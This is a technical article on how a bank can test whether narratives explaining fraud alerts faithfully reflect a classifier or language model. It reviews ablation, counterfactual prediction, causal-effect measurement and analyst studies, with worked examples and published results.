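Even clean results would not have tested whether a narrative was faithful, because AUC measures how well a model ranks a whole set of transactions. Calculating it also requires knowing which transactions were frauds. If an ablation lowered every transaction's log-odds by the same amount, every fraud score would fall but the AUC would not change. To test its narratives, a bank has to measure how much the ablation changes each alert's own score.

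### Choosing between tests that disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The bank-code narrative has higher comprehensiveness than one that names the bank code, the device and the amount (0.863 against 0.762). But the second narrative has better sufficiency, because its three features alone reproduce the full score of 0.881, while the bank-code narrative's features, R, D and P, reproduce only 0.731.

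Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts don't depend on a strange model. They construct one with four features and a score of 20, in which adding a feature never lowers the score. Their third measure is infidelity, the average squared difference between the changes that the attributions predict and the changes that occur. Each measure prefers a different explanation:

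| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency, as score lost (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation with a perfect infidelity score is the worst on both of the other measures. In this example, infidelity is measured only by changing one feature at a time. If it were measured that way for the invented payment, a table that gives 0 to both the device and the payee would score best.

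Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to the definition of faithfulness rather than to measurement error. They argue that faithfulness requires an explanation to make a true claim about the model but leaves open what the claim is. A list of features might mean that the score depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. They reconstruct eight published criteria and find that each makes its own choices about which altered cases to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They recommend making those choices explicitly and justifying them by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

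They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors have Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. The notice would give an applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly no reason to check that record.

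Ranking the reasons by their separate effects would fix this example but fail in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, as with the device and the payee. Correcting only one factor leaves the penalty in place, so both drop off the list. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open, but they conclude that the applicant should be compared with one who was only just approved, because the notice is meant to show people where they fell short.

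The general method carries over to fraud alerts, but that last conclusion doesn't carry over well, because typical honest payments are the better comparison there. An analyst reads the reasons, looks for an innocent explanation of each, and releases the payment if they all have one. Using the narrative this way is safe only if the payment would not have been an alert without those reasons. Comprehensiveness tests this, provided the tester ablates the named features together and checks the result against the threshold for every alert, since an average over many alerts would hide the ones that fail.

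The conflict between the two good narratives hardly matters by this standard, because removing the features that either one names brings the score far below 0.5. The score is 0.018 without the bank code, device and payee, and 0.119 without the bank code, device and amount. An analyst who found innocent explanations for everything in the night-time narrative would release a payment that still scored 0.731 without those features.

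## Predicting the score on altered transactions

Ablation tests the features a narrative names, but an analyst can also infer from a narrative how the score would change if the payment were different. For example, "The receiving bank carries a high-risk code" suggests that the same payment to another bank would have scored lower, perhaps low enough to go through. The tester can check this by having the classifier score a counterfactual, which is an altered version of the payment.

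The night-time narrative fails such a check twice. A reader would expect no alert for an ordinary amount sent at noon from a known device, but that payment still scores 0.731, as in the ablation test. The narrative also omits the receiving bank, so a reader would expect a different bank to make no difference. But changing only the bank, to one without the high-risk code, would have given a score of 0.269 and no alert.

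Readers may draw different conclusions from the same explanation, so a fuller test has people or language models read it and predict the classifier's output on other cases. The test measures simulatability, or how accurate these predictions are. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes that an explanation should be general, so that readers can infer what the model does with other inputs, and precise, so that their inferences are correct. For some altered cases, the explanation gives no basis for a prediction.

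When a reader can't predict the model's score from the explanation, the tester can record "can't tell" or make the reader guess. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required a prediction for every case, because otherwise an explanation that covered only a few easy cases could get a perfect test score.

### Choosing the altered payments

The altered payments should be ones that could really occur. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) took their altered cases from real records. For each case in seven tabular datasets, they looked for other records that differed from it in at most two features. They argue that changing only one feature misses interactions between features, while a case that differs too much from the original tests knowledge that the explanation did not contain.

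A bank will rarely find two payments that match on all but two of several hundred features. Mayne and colleagues grouped numbers into bands, which makes matches more common. The bank could also edit a real payment and recalculate the columns that depend on the edited values, as in ablation.

Some of the changes should sound important but have no effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, included such cases in a test of explanations of language models' behaviour. They used an investigating model to try edits that might plausibly matter, and turned the ones that hardly changed the behaviour into false claims for the predictor to reject. They left out edits with a moderate effect. For the invented payment, a good false claim is that moving the time to noon lowers the score, because many readers would expect it to.

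The test also needs balanced outcomes. If 90% of altered payments still trigger alerts, someone who always predicts an alert will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal chose altered cases so that each had a 50% chance of keeping the original prediction.

### Predictions without the narrative

Even with balanced cases, a reader can predict a lot without any explanation. Anyone who has worked in fraud detection will guess that a known device makes a payment safer, and a sensible classifier's scores will often match that guess. If the tester measured accuracy only after people had read the narrative, the tester would credit the narrative for what they already knew.

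Hase and Bansal introduced a control in which people predict a model's output before they see any explanations. Trained undergraduates did this for a neural network that classified people's incomes from census data, and they were right about 71% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. LIME explanations then raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. None of the other four explanation methods had a clear effect on these data. Without the first round of predictions, all five methods might have looked successful.

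The predictor therefore sees the original payment, the classifier's output and the altered payment, and makes a prediction. The predictor then does the same with the narrative added. The result is the gain:

gain = accuracy with the narrative − accuracy without it

If accuracy without the narrative is already high, there is little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

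normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the narrative)

A value of 1 means that the narrative corrected every error, and a negative value means that it misled the predictor.

The predictor must not be able to run the classifier. Karvonen and colleagues barred their predictors from running the altered case, since that would reveal the answer. They point out that good predictions have no practical value in themselves when anyone can run the model. A bank's tester likewise already has the altered scores, and uses the predictions to find out whether the explanation gives its reader a correct understanding of the classifier.

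### Ten versions of the invented payment

There are ten ways to change exactly two of the invented payment's five features from yes to no. Five of these changes bring the score below the threshold and five do not, so the set is already balanced.

Suppose that readers treat a narrative's three reasons as equally important and predict that the payment will be cleared if at least two of them no longer apply. Their predictions would be:

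| Features changed | Fraud score | Actual outcome | After the night-time narrative (A, N, D) | After the bank-code narrative (R, D, P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and N; A and D | 0.731 | alert | cleared (wrong) | alert |
| N and D | 0.881 | alert | cleared (wrong) | alert |
| A and P | 0.731 | alert | alert | alert |
| N and P | 0.881 | alert | alert | alert |
| A and R | 0.119 | cleared | alert (wrong) | alert (wrong) |
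| N and R | 0.269 | cleared | alert (wrong) | alert (wrong) |
| D and P; D and R; P and R | 0.269 | cleared | alert (wrong) | cleared |

Readers of the night-time narrative get two of the ten right, and readers of the bank-code narrative get eight. If an analyst with no narrative got six right, the bank-code narrative would have a gain of 0.2, or half the possible improvement. The night-time narrative would have a gain of −0.4, so the analyst would do better without it.

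The gain also depends on the reader. An analyst who already distrusted the receiving bank might predict eight correctly without help. The bank-code narrative would then have a gain of 0, even though it was just as accurate.

The wording of the question matters even more. If the tester asks only whether the score would fall, and readers say yes whenever a named feature changes, readers of either narrative get seven of the ten right. Most of the changes lower the score at least slightly, so even a reader given the wrong reasons can predict the direction. To tell the two narratives apart, the tester has to ask whether the payment would still trigger an alert, or how far the score would fall.

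### A test on money-laundering alerts

The closest published test to fraud work involves no predictor. In April 2026, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, had a language model decide whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate money-laundering alerts. The model received policy documents, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, and had to cite them in its reasons. The researchers then altered the alerts in three ways and checked how the system responded:

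| Change | Examples | What counted as a coherent response |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a fact | Remove a sign that someone split up a large sum to avoid notice, change a counterparty's risk level, or widen the time window | A separate validator's risk score or decision changes, and the model's new reasons and citations fit the altered facts |
| Removing evidence | Take away an important item that the model had cited | The model stops citing it and adjusts its reasons or decision in the expected direction |
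| Making an irrelevant change | Reorder equivalent transactions or add slight noise | The decision stays the same |

The method tests both the model's decision and its rationale. The model generates edits to the transaction's facts based on its explanation, and rules exclude edits that would produce impossible values, such as negative amounts.

Torres and colleagues compared their full system with two simpler versions of it and three conventional methods. F1 combines the share of escalated alerts that were truly suspicious with the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated, and a perfect score is 1.

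| System | F1 for escalation | Alerts with a valid decision-changing edit | Coherent response to removed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.29 | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.51 | – | – |
| Graph neural network | 0.56 | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

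Even the full system responded incoherently to about a quarter of the removals. A narrative can cite a real document that did not influence the decision, and checking the citation itself would not reveal this.

The improvement from 0.57 to 0.76 is weaker evidence than it looks. The full system uses counterfactual checks to accept or reject its own output, so it had an advantage when the researchers scored it on similar checks. The validator, which could be a set of rules or a small scoring model, decided which edits were valid, so the middle column partly measures agreement with the validator rather than with the language model's own decisions. The data were synthetic, and the paper neither names the language models nor includes the section on the counterfactual protocol that it refers to. The results table has no figure for irrelevant changes.

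A bank that scores payments with a separate classifier can adapt the method, but it has to alter the payment itself, not just the evidence given to the language model. Deleting the bank code from the attribution table would change the narrative but leave the fraud score at 0.881. If the tester instead changes the receiving bank, rescores the payment and calculates new attributions, the score should fall to 0.269 and the new narrative should no longer cite the code.

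### Fluency, confidence and accuracy

Two studies by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth measured whether explanations help with prediction. Both concern language models that answer questions, so their figures do not apply to fraud scores, but the studies reveal problems that any test of this kind may have.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth showed 28 people yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to altered questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. An analyst who gained this much confidence but so little accuracy might stop checking.

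The participants' comments help explain the small gain. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, and less when the altered question changed a condition they had not discussed. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

The results also depended on how the questions were altered. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the researchers added relevant facts to the original question, but accuracy fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the questions. A bank could therefore make its narratives look more or less useful by choosing different alterations.

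Language models acting as predictors gained far more from the explanations than people did. The weaker predictor improved by about 30 points on average and the stronger one by about 15, partly because the stronger one was already better without explanations. These averages also include explanations by two other models. On the questions that people answered, a language model made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time.

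*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) gives a more hopeful result for automated predictors. Algorithms trained to make the predictions did relatively well with explanations that also helped people. A bank would still need to test this on its own analysts, because explanations can help or hurt depending on the predictor's skill. When Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

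In June, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation for the same answers. Three language models answered questions about passages of text, and an attribution method identified the sentences and words that had most influenced each answer. The researchers put this evidence into fixed templates and also had GPT-4o mini rewrite it as fluent prose. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answers to 1,204 other questions about the same passages. The gains are in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

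| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Template that quotes the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Fluent rewriting of the attribution evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Template that names the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The stilted template was much more useful than the fluent prose. This matters for fraud narratives, which also turn attributions into prose, but the wording may not be the only reason for the difference. The predictor had the questions and the original answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence gave it new information, possibly including the answer to the next question. A paraphrase could leave that information out. For one of the models, even a randomly chosen sentence improved prediction by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the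 most influential sentence. The attributions clearly helped, but part of the gain came from having more of the text.

Step-by-step reasoning had the same problem. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the task rather than about Llama.

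A second predictor, DeepSeek-R1, also gained less from the fluent version than from the quoted sentence, but the difference was much smaller (0.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the first predictor). The direction of the finding is therefore more reliable than its size.

A bank can avoid the missing-passage problem by giving the predictor the full transaction record in both conditions. It should also test a narrative with randomly chosen features, and one written for a different classifier that flagged the same payment. If these narratives help the predictor as much as the real one does, the gain comes from general information about fraud.

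### What prediction adds to ablation

Prediction can test parts of a narrative that ablation does not. A bank could replace the bank-code narrative with this one: "The payment is an alert because the receiving bank carries a high-risk code and either the device or the payee is new. Without the code, or with both a known device and a known payee, it would not be an alert." Both versions name R, D and P, so they have the same comprehensiveness, 0.863. But a reader who applied the new version correctly would predict all ten outcomes in the table, compared with eight for the original. Ablation also doesn't test whether a narrative gives the correct direction of an effect or identifies which change would bring the payment below the threshold.

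Unlike ablation, however, a prediction test depends on which altered cases the tester chooses and on how well the predictor reads and reasons. A gain near zero could mean that the narrative is wrong, that the predictor already knew its contents, or that the altered payments involved features missing from it. Hase and Bansal see the variety of cases as an advantage, because in masking tests the tester decides in advance how the model should behave on one fixed kind of alteration. But that variety also gives a bank more ways to obtain a flattering result, so the tester should choose the altered payments and the question before reading any narratives.

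## When a language model makes the fraud decision itself

The tests so far relied on a separate classifier. Most of them are harder to run when a language model explains its own decision.

Even without an attribution table, a tester can calculate Shapley values by changing the features in the prompt and recording the answers, but this takes many calls to the model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used a sampling method with four random orders of 21 features and five reference cases. That comes to about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls for one case, or 110,000 for a sample of 250 cases.

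The same payment may also trigger an alert in one run and not in the next, because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. Rescoring a payment once after changing it therefore proves little. The tester has to run the original and the altered payment many times and compare how often each triggers an alert.

A tester who shortens a language model's prompt to save money is testing a different classifier, because asking for an explanation can change the decision, and so can the format of the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which asking for an explanation made language models less accurate. When Tan and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead of a score from 1 to 5, Gemma 3-12B's F1 on one set of card payments fell from 0.79 to 0.26, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.31 to 0.49.

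### A fraud classifier that reads past cases

Tan and colleagues' system, FinFRE-RAG, first trains a random forest on past transactions, solely to rank features by importance, and keeps the top ten. For each new transaction, it finds past transactions with the same values on the most important categorical features, then picks the 20 of these whose numerical features are most similar. The language model reads short descriptions of these 20 transactions and their outcomes before it scores the new one.

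The researchers tested six open-weight models on 8,000 transactions from each of four public datasets. These are the F1 results for two of them and for two conventional classifiers, XGBoost and TabM, a neural network for tables:

| Classifier | CCF (European cards) | CCFRAUD (simulated cards) | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B alone | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3-12B with past cases | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
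| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with past cases | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The past cases clearly helped, although TabM did better on all four datasets. The CCF and PaySim figures are imprecise because each test sample contained only about 14 frauds.

All these figures measure the labels. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were faithful. They discuss a few examples and acknowledge that they had no systematic human review.

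Their error analysis, however, gives a reason to doubt the explanations. Gemma 3 often relied on how many of the retrieved cases were frauds rather than on how the new transaction differed from them. The PaySim sample had 13 frauds. For 11 of them, every retrieved case was a fraud, and for the other two, none was. All six language models had a recall of 0.85, or 11 out of 13. If the labels of the retrieved cases decided the score, an explanation that cites the transaction's amount or type is unfaithful, even if those details fit well.

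A bank could test this by leaving the payment as it is and swapping the labels on the retrieved cases. If the alert disappears, the labels influenced the decision and a faithful explanation has to mention them. For the $12 payment, GPT-OSS-20B cited five retrieved cases as support, but only rerunning the model without them would show whether they affected the score.

### Stated effects compared with SHAP values

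Two studies from late 2025 compared what language models stated about features with SHAP values for the same models. Neither used fraud data.

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, used about 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. Three small open models estimated the probability that a borrower would repay. Their AUCs were 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree classifier. The researchers then asked the models whether each feature would count for or against an application and compared the answers with SHAP plots for two features. The answers matched the plots for the loan's sub-grade, a credit rating. In all three models' answers, a higher ratio of debt to income counted against the borrower, but Gemma-2-9B's SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. The study gives no overall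 rate of agreement, and two features would be too few to establish one.

The other study, by AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, does measure agreement. Its tasks were to predict which Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, which LendingClub loans would be repaid, and which finance professionals in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licences. For each numerical feature, the researchers correlated its values with its SHAP values. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative and anything between as neutral. The language model had to choose among the same three answers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table shows averages over the three tasks:

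| Language model | AUC | Stated effects that match SHAP | The same, when the prompt also asks for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.637 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.614 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.551 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 | 45.6% | 47.2% |

With only 47 features across the three tasks, Qwen's and Mistral's results are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Gemma did better than guessing but was wrong about more than 40% of the features. Accurate predictions did not always accompany agreement between a model's stated effects and its SHAP values. On the licence task, Llama's predictions were worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.439, yet its stated effects matched its SHAP values for nine of 15 features.

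These results are weaker evidence about self-explanations than they appear. The researchers asked what impact a feature would have on the task, not how it had affected the model's own predictions, and they did not refer to any particular case. A model could give a sensible answer about bankruptcy in general and be marked wrong because its own predictions did not follow that answer. The SHAP values may also be inaccurate, because the researchers used K-means to condense their reference data to five typical rows. The same shortcut changed the top features in tests by Hwang and colleagues.

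The study does show that a small language model's general statements about features are a poor guide to how it uses them. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that these statements come from the features' names, since words like "profit" sound favourable. They suggest replacing the names with neutral codes and checking whether the statements change. A bank could run the same test on the feature names "new device" and "high-risk code".

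### Measuring what changes the decision

A more direct method is to change the facts of a case and compare their effects with the reasons the model gives. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, do this in five steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's age or occupation, along with other plausible values. It also sorts the concepts into categories.
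2. The second model rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. A statistical model estimates how much each change affects the distribution of answers. This is the concept's causal effect.
5. The second model reads the explanations and counts how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between these rates and the causal effects, from −1 to 1.

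The causal effect in the fourth step is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

causal effect = Σ p(y) × ln[ p(y) / q(y) ]

Here q(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, p(y) is its probability after the change, and the sum is over all possible answers. If a concept has several alternative values, the method averages the result over them.

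Even 50 answers leave a lot of random error, so a hierarchical statistical model estimates all the effects together. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size across a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender affects many hiring decisions, for example, the model treats it as likely to affect the next one too. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can make an exceptional case look more typical than it is.

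Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions designed to expose social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The models' faithfulness scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on the first set and from 0.30 to 0.50 on the second. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both sets, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the ranking is unreliable.

Individual cases are more informative than the average score. In one medical question, a patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it, while all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A bank would want to know about such an omission even if the average score were good.

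### The same test on a payment

Suppose a language model replaces the invented classifier and triggers alerts at the same rates as the classifier's fraud scores. It would flag the original payment in about 44 of 50 runs. Changing one feature at a time gives these results:

| Feature changed | Share of runs with an alert | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| R (bank code) | 0.269 | 1.01 |
| A (large amount) | 0.731 | 0.08 |
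| D, P or N | 0.881 | 0 |

The correlation with these effects is −0.59 if every explanation cites the amount, the time and the device, as the night-time narrative does. It is only 0.36 if every explanation cites the bank code, the device and the payee, although all three contribute to the alert. It would be almost 1 if every explanation cited the bank code alone.

The cause is again that when only the device or only the payee is changed, the other still supports the model's decision. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail on correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once. If the tester treats the device and the payee as a single concept and changes both, that concept has a causal effect of 1.01. The bank-code explanation's score then rises to almost 1, while the night-time explanation's score stays at about −0.58.

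With a system like FinFRE-RAG, the tester also has to decide whether to hold the retrieved cases fixed. Changing the bank code may bring up different past cases, which may change the decision. Holding the cases fixed measures how the bank code affects the language model's reading of the payment, while letting the system search again measures its effect on the whole system. The labels of the past cases should count as a separate concept, since they may affect the decision more than anything in the payment.

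With ten features and 50 runs of each version, the test takes 550 calls per payment. A bank can run that many for a sample of payments but probably not for every alert.

### Evidence that self-explanations help prediction

The best case for self-explanations comes from the February 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues. They tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets covering health, business and ethics, but not fraud. Five language models acted as the predictors.

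The explanations improved the accuracy of these predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, a share called the normalised gain. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

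Some explanations are much worse than these averages suggest. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. About 15% of the smallest model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6–9% for the leading commercial models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the four men.

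The gain also varied between tasks, from 6% on moral dilemmas like this one to 43% on diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not clearly help or made predictions worse. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model whose explanations work well on medical records will explain fraud decisions equally well.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The difference was consistent across all five families, so it is probably real, but explanations from other models still produced about nine-tenths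 of the gain. That may be because the models decide in similar ways, or because any competent explanation contains some information about the task. A bank can run the same control by substituting a second language model's explanation of each alert.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the usual tests, which edit an input and compare the outputs, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency means that a model's answers and explanations fit together. A faithful explanation should pass these tests, but so might one that has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

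For example, a language model might flag payments to high-risk banks and have separately learned that explanations of flagged payments usually mention the bank. Its explanations would pass the edit test because these two learned patterns happened to match. The patterns might stop matching on an unusual payment or after an update.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose calculating Shapley values for every word of the input twice, once for its influence on the answer and once for its influence on the explanation, and comparing the two sets. If the bank code had a large effect on the score but almost none on the explanation, the tester would have a reason to distrust the explanation. The researchers call this a measure of self-consistency too, because similar influences do not prove that the same process produced both outputs. When they ran it and the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks,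 the results differed widely, so passing one test does not imply passing another.

How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation claims. Changing the bank code in repeated runs can confirm "The bank code raised the score", which is a claim about inputs and outputs, but no test of this kind can confirm a claim about an internal process, such as "I weighed the bank code against the customer's history". A bank can avoid much of the problem by allowing only claims about inputs and outputs in its narratives.

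In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Their reasons are that outputs vary between runs, that trivial changes to a prompt can alter the answer, and that a language model may fill in missing information from general knowledge or react to an unnatural input. Their position paper contains no new experiments and does not discuss simulatability, so it does not refute the results on prediction.

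Repeated runs, as in the method by Matton and colleagues, largely deal with the first problem. The third is less damaging than it sounds, because if a model still flags a payment after the tester removes the cited reason, the explanation may well be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can count as evidence of unfaithfulness. Replacing a fact instead of deleting it helps, because a prompt that says the payment took place at noon leaves the model less to infer than one that omits the time.

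The tester also needs to control for the model's sensitivity to wording. They can reword the payment's description without changing any facts, for example by listing the features in a different order, and measure how much the alert rate changes. Suppose it falls from 88% to 75%. Then a fall to 73% after changing the amount to an ordinary one would be no evidence that the amount mattered, but a fall to 27% after changing the bank code would still be evidence that the bank code did.

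## What fraud analysts' judgements can and cannot show

A bank might skip the technical tests and ask its fraud analysts, who read the narratives every day, whether the explanations are good. It could also check whether analysts make better decisions with explanations than without them. Researchers have tried both, beginning with a small experiment in 2021.

### Three analysts and two experiments

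Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts review 1,300 past payments to an online retailer, half of them fraudulent. The retailer's system automatically accepts payments with low fraud scores and declines those with high ones, so the analysts saw only the uncertain cases in between. They worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the fraud score added, and finally with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, calculated with SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

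The analysts were most accurate, at 62%, with neither a score nor an explanation. Seeing the fraud score made them faster but lowered their accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 57–60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, ran a new version of the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using only payments the analysts had not seen before. They used the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and let the analysts send doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work. They also increased the sample to 500 payments per condition and asked the same questions about confidence in every condition. They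 describe the gain from explanations in the earlier experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not.

Two of the conditions used placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the IP address.

The researchers also measured the cost of mistakes. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a wrongly declined payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value, to allow for lost sales and lost customers. They then divided the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned, including customers' expected future purchases. The table compares the two experiments. The times include ten minutes for every payment sent to a senior colleague.

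| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021 | Accuracy in 2022 | Revenue lost in 2022 | Average time in 2022 | Sure of their decision in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s | 12% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s | 24% |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s | 27% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s | 33% |
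| The same with LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s | 36% |
| The same with random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s | similar to score alone |
| The same with irrelevant facts | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s | similar to score alone |

This time the score raised accuracy, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment, and TreeInterpreter by about 14. In the peer-reviewed 2024 version, Amarasinghe and colleagues got almost the same figures after controlling for the individual analyst and the value of the payment.

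The experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of each change, but the fraud rate is a strong candidate for explaining the different results. In 2021, the analysts caught only 25–36% of the frauds, as might be expected of people who mostly see honest payments. When half of the sample is fraudulent, expecting most payments to be honest is enough to keep accuracy low.

Accuracy is also misleading at a 15% fraud rate, because someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. The score improved accuracy by almost six points but hardly changed the revenue lost. It mainly led analysts to decline fewer honest payments, and those mistakes cost the retailer much less than missed frauds.

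### Random reasons and sensible reasons

Analysts lost 9.7% of revenue when they were given SHAP explanations and 9.0% when they were given a placebo, a list of randomly picked features. Nobody would expect the random list to be faithful, so analysts should have done worse with it if the quality of their decisions could stand in for a faithfulness test.

Real and random explanations may still differ in usefulness. With 500 payments in each condition, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of about five points in accuracy. The analysts also saw the random explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. But a bank that judged its explanations by a trial of this size could not have told the real ones from the random ones.

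The analysts noticed that something was wrong. They rated the quality of the information much lower in the placebo conditions, even lower than when they had only the transaction data, although they still had all of that data and the score. Their ratings can therefore expose reasons that make no sense. They would probably not rate the night-time narrative poorly, because a large payment at night from a new device makes sense as a warning sign.

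Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts afterwards. One said that how closely they considered an explanation depended on whether the explanations consistently fitted their knowledge and experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, which made them faster. The third read the explanations carefully and double-checked them. These are reasonable ways to review payments, but they compare the explanation with the payment or with experience, not with the classifier.

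Even a clear improvement in analysts' decisions would not show that the explanations were faithful. A narrative may say that a payment was flagged because it was made at night, even though the time played no part in the model's score. If thieves really do prefer to act at night, an analyst who relies on that narrative can still be right to block a fraudulent payment. A faithful narrative for a false alert may also persuade the analyst to block an honest payment.

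### Confidence without accuracy

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published a larger study of how people use attributions. Its 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets. One dataset contained real card payments, and the others covered credit, income and maternal health.

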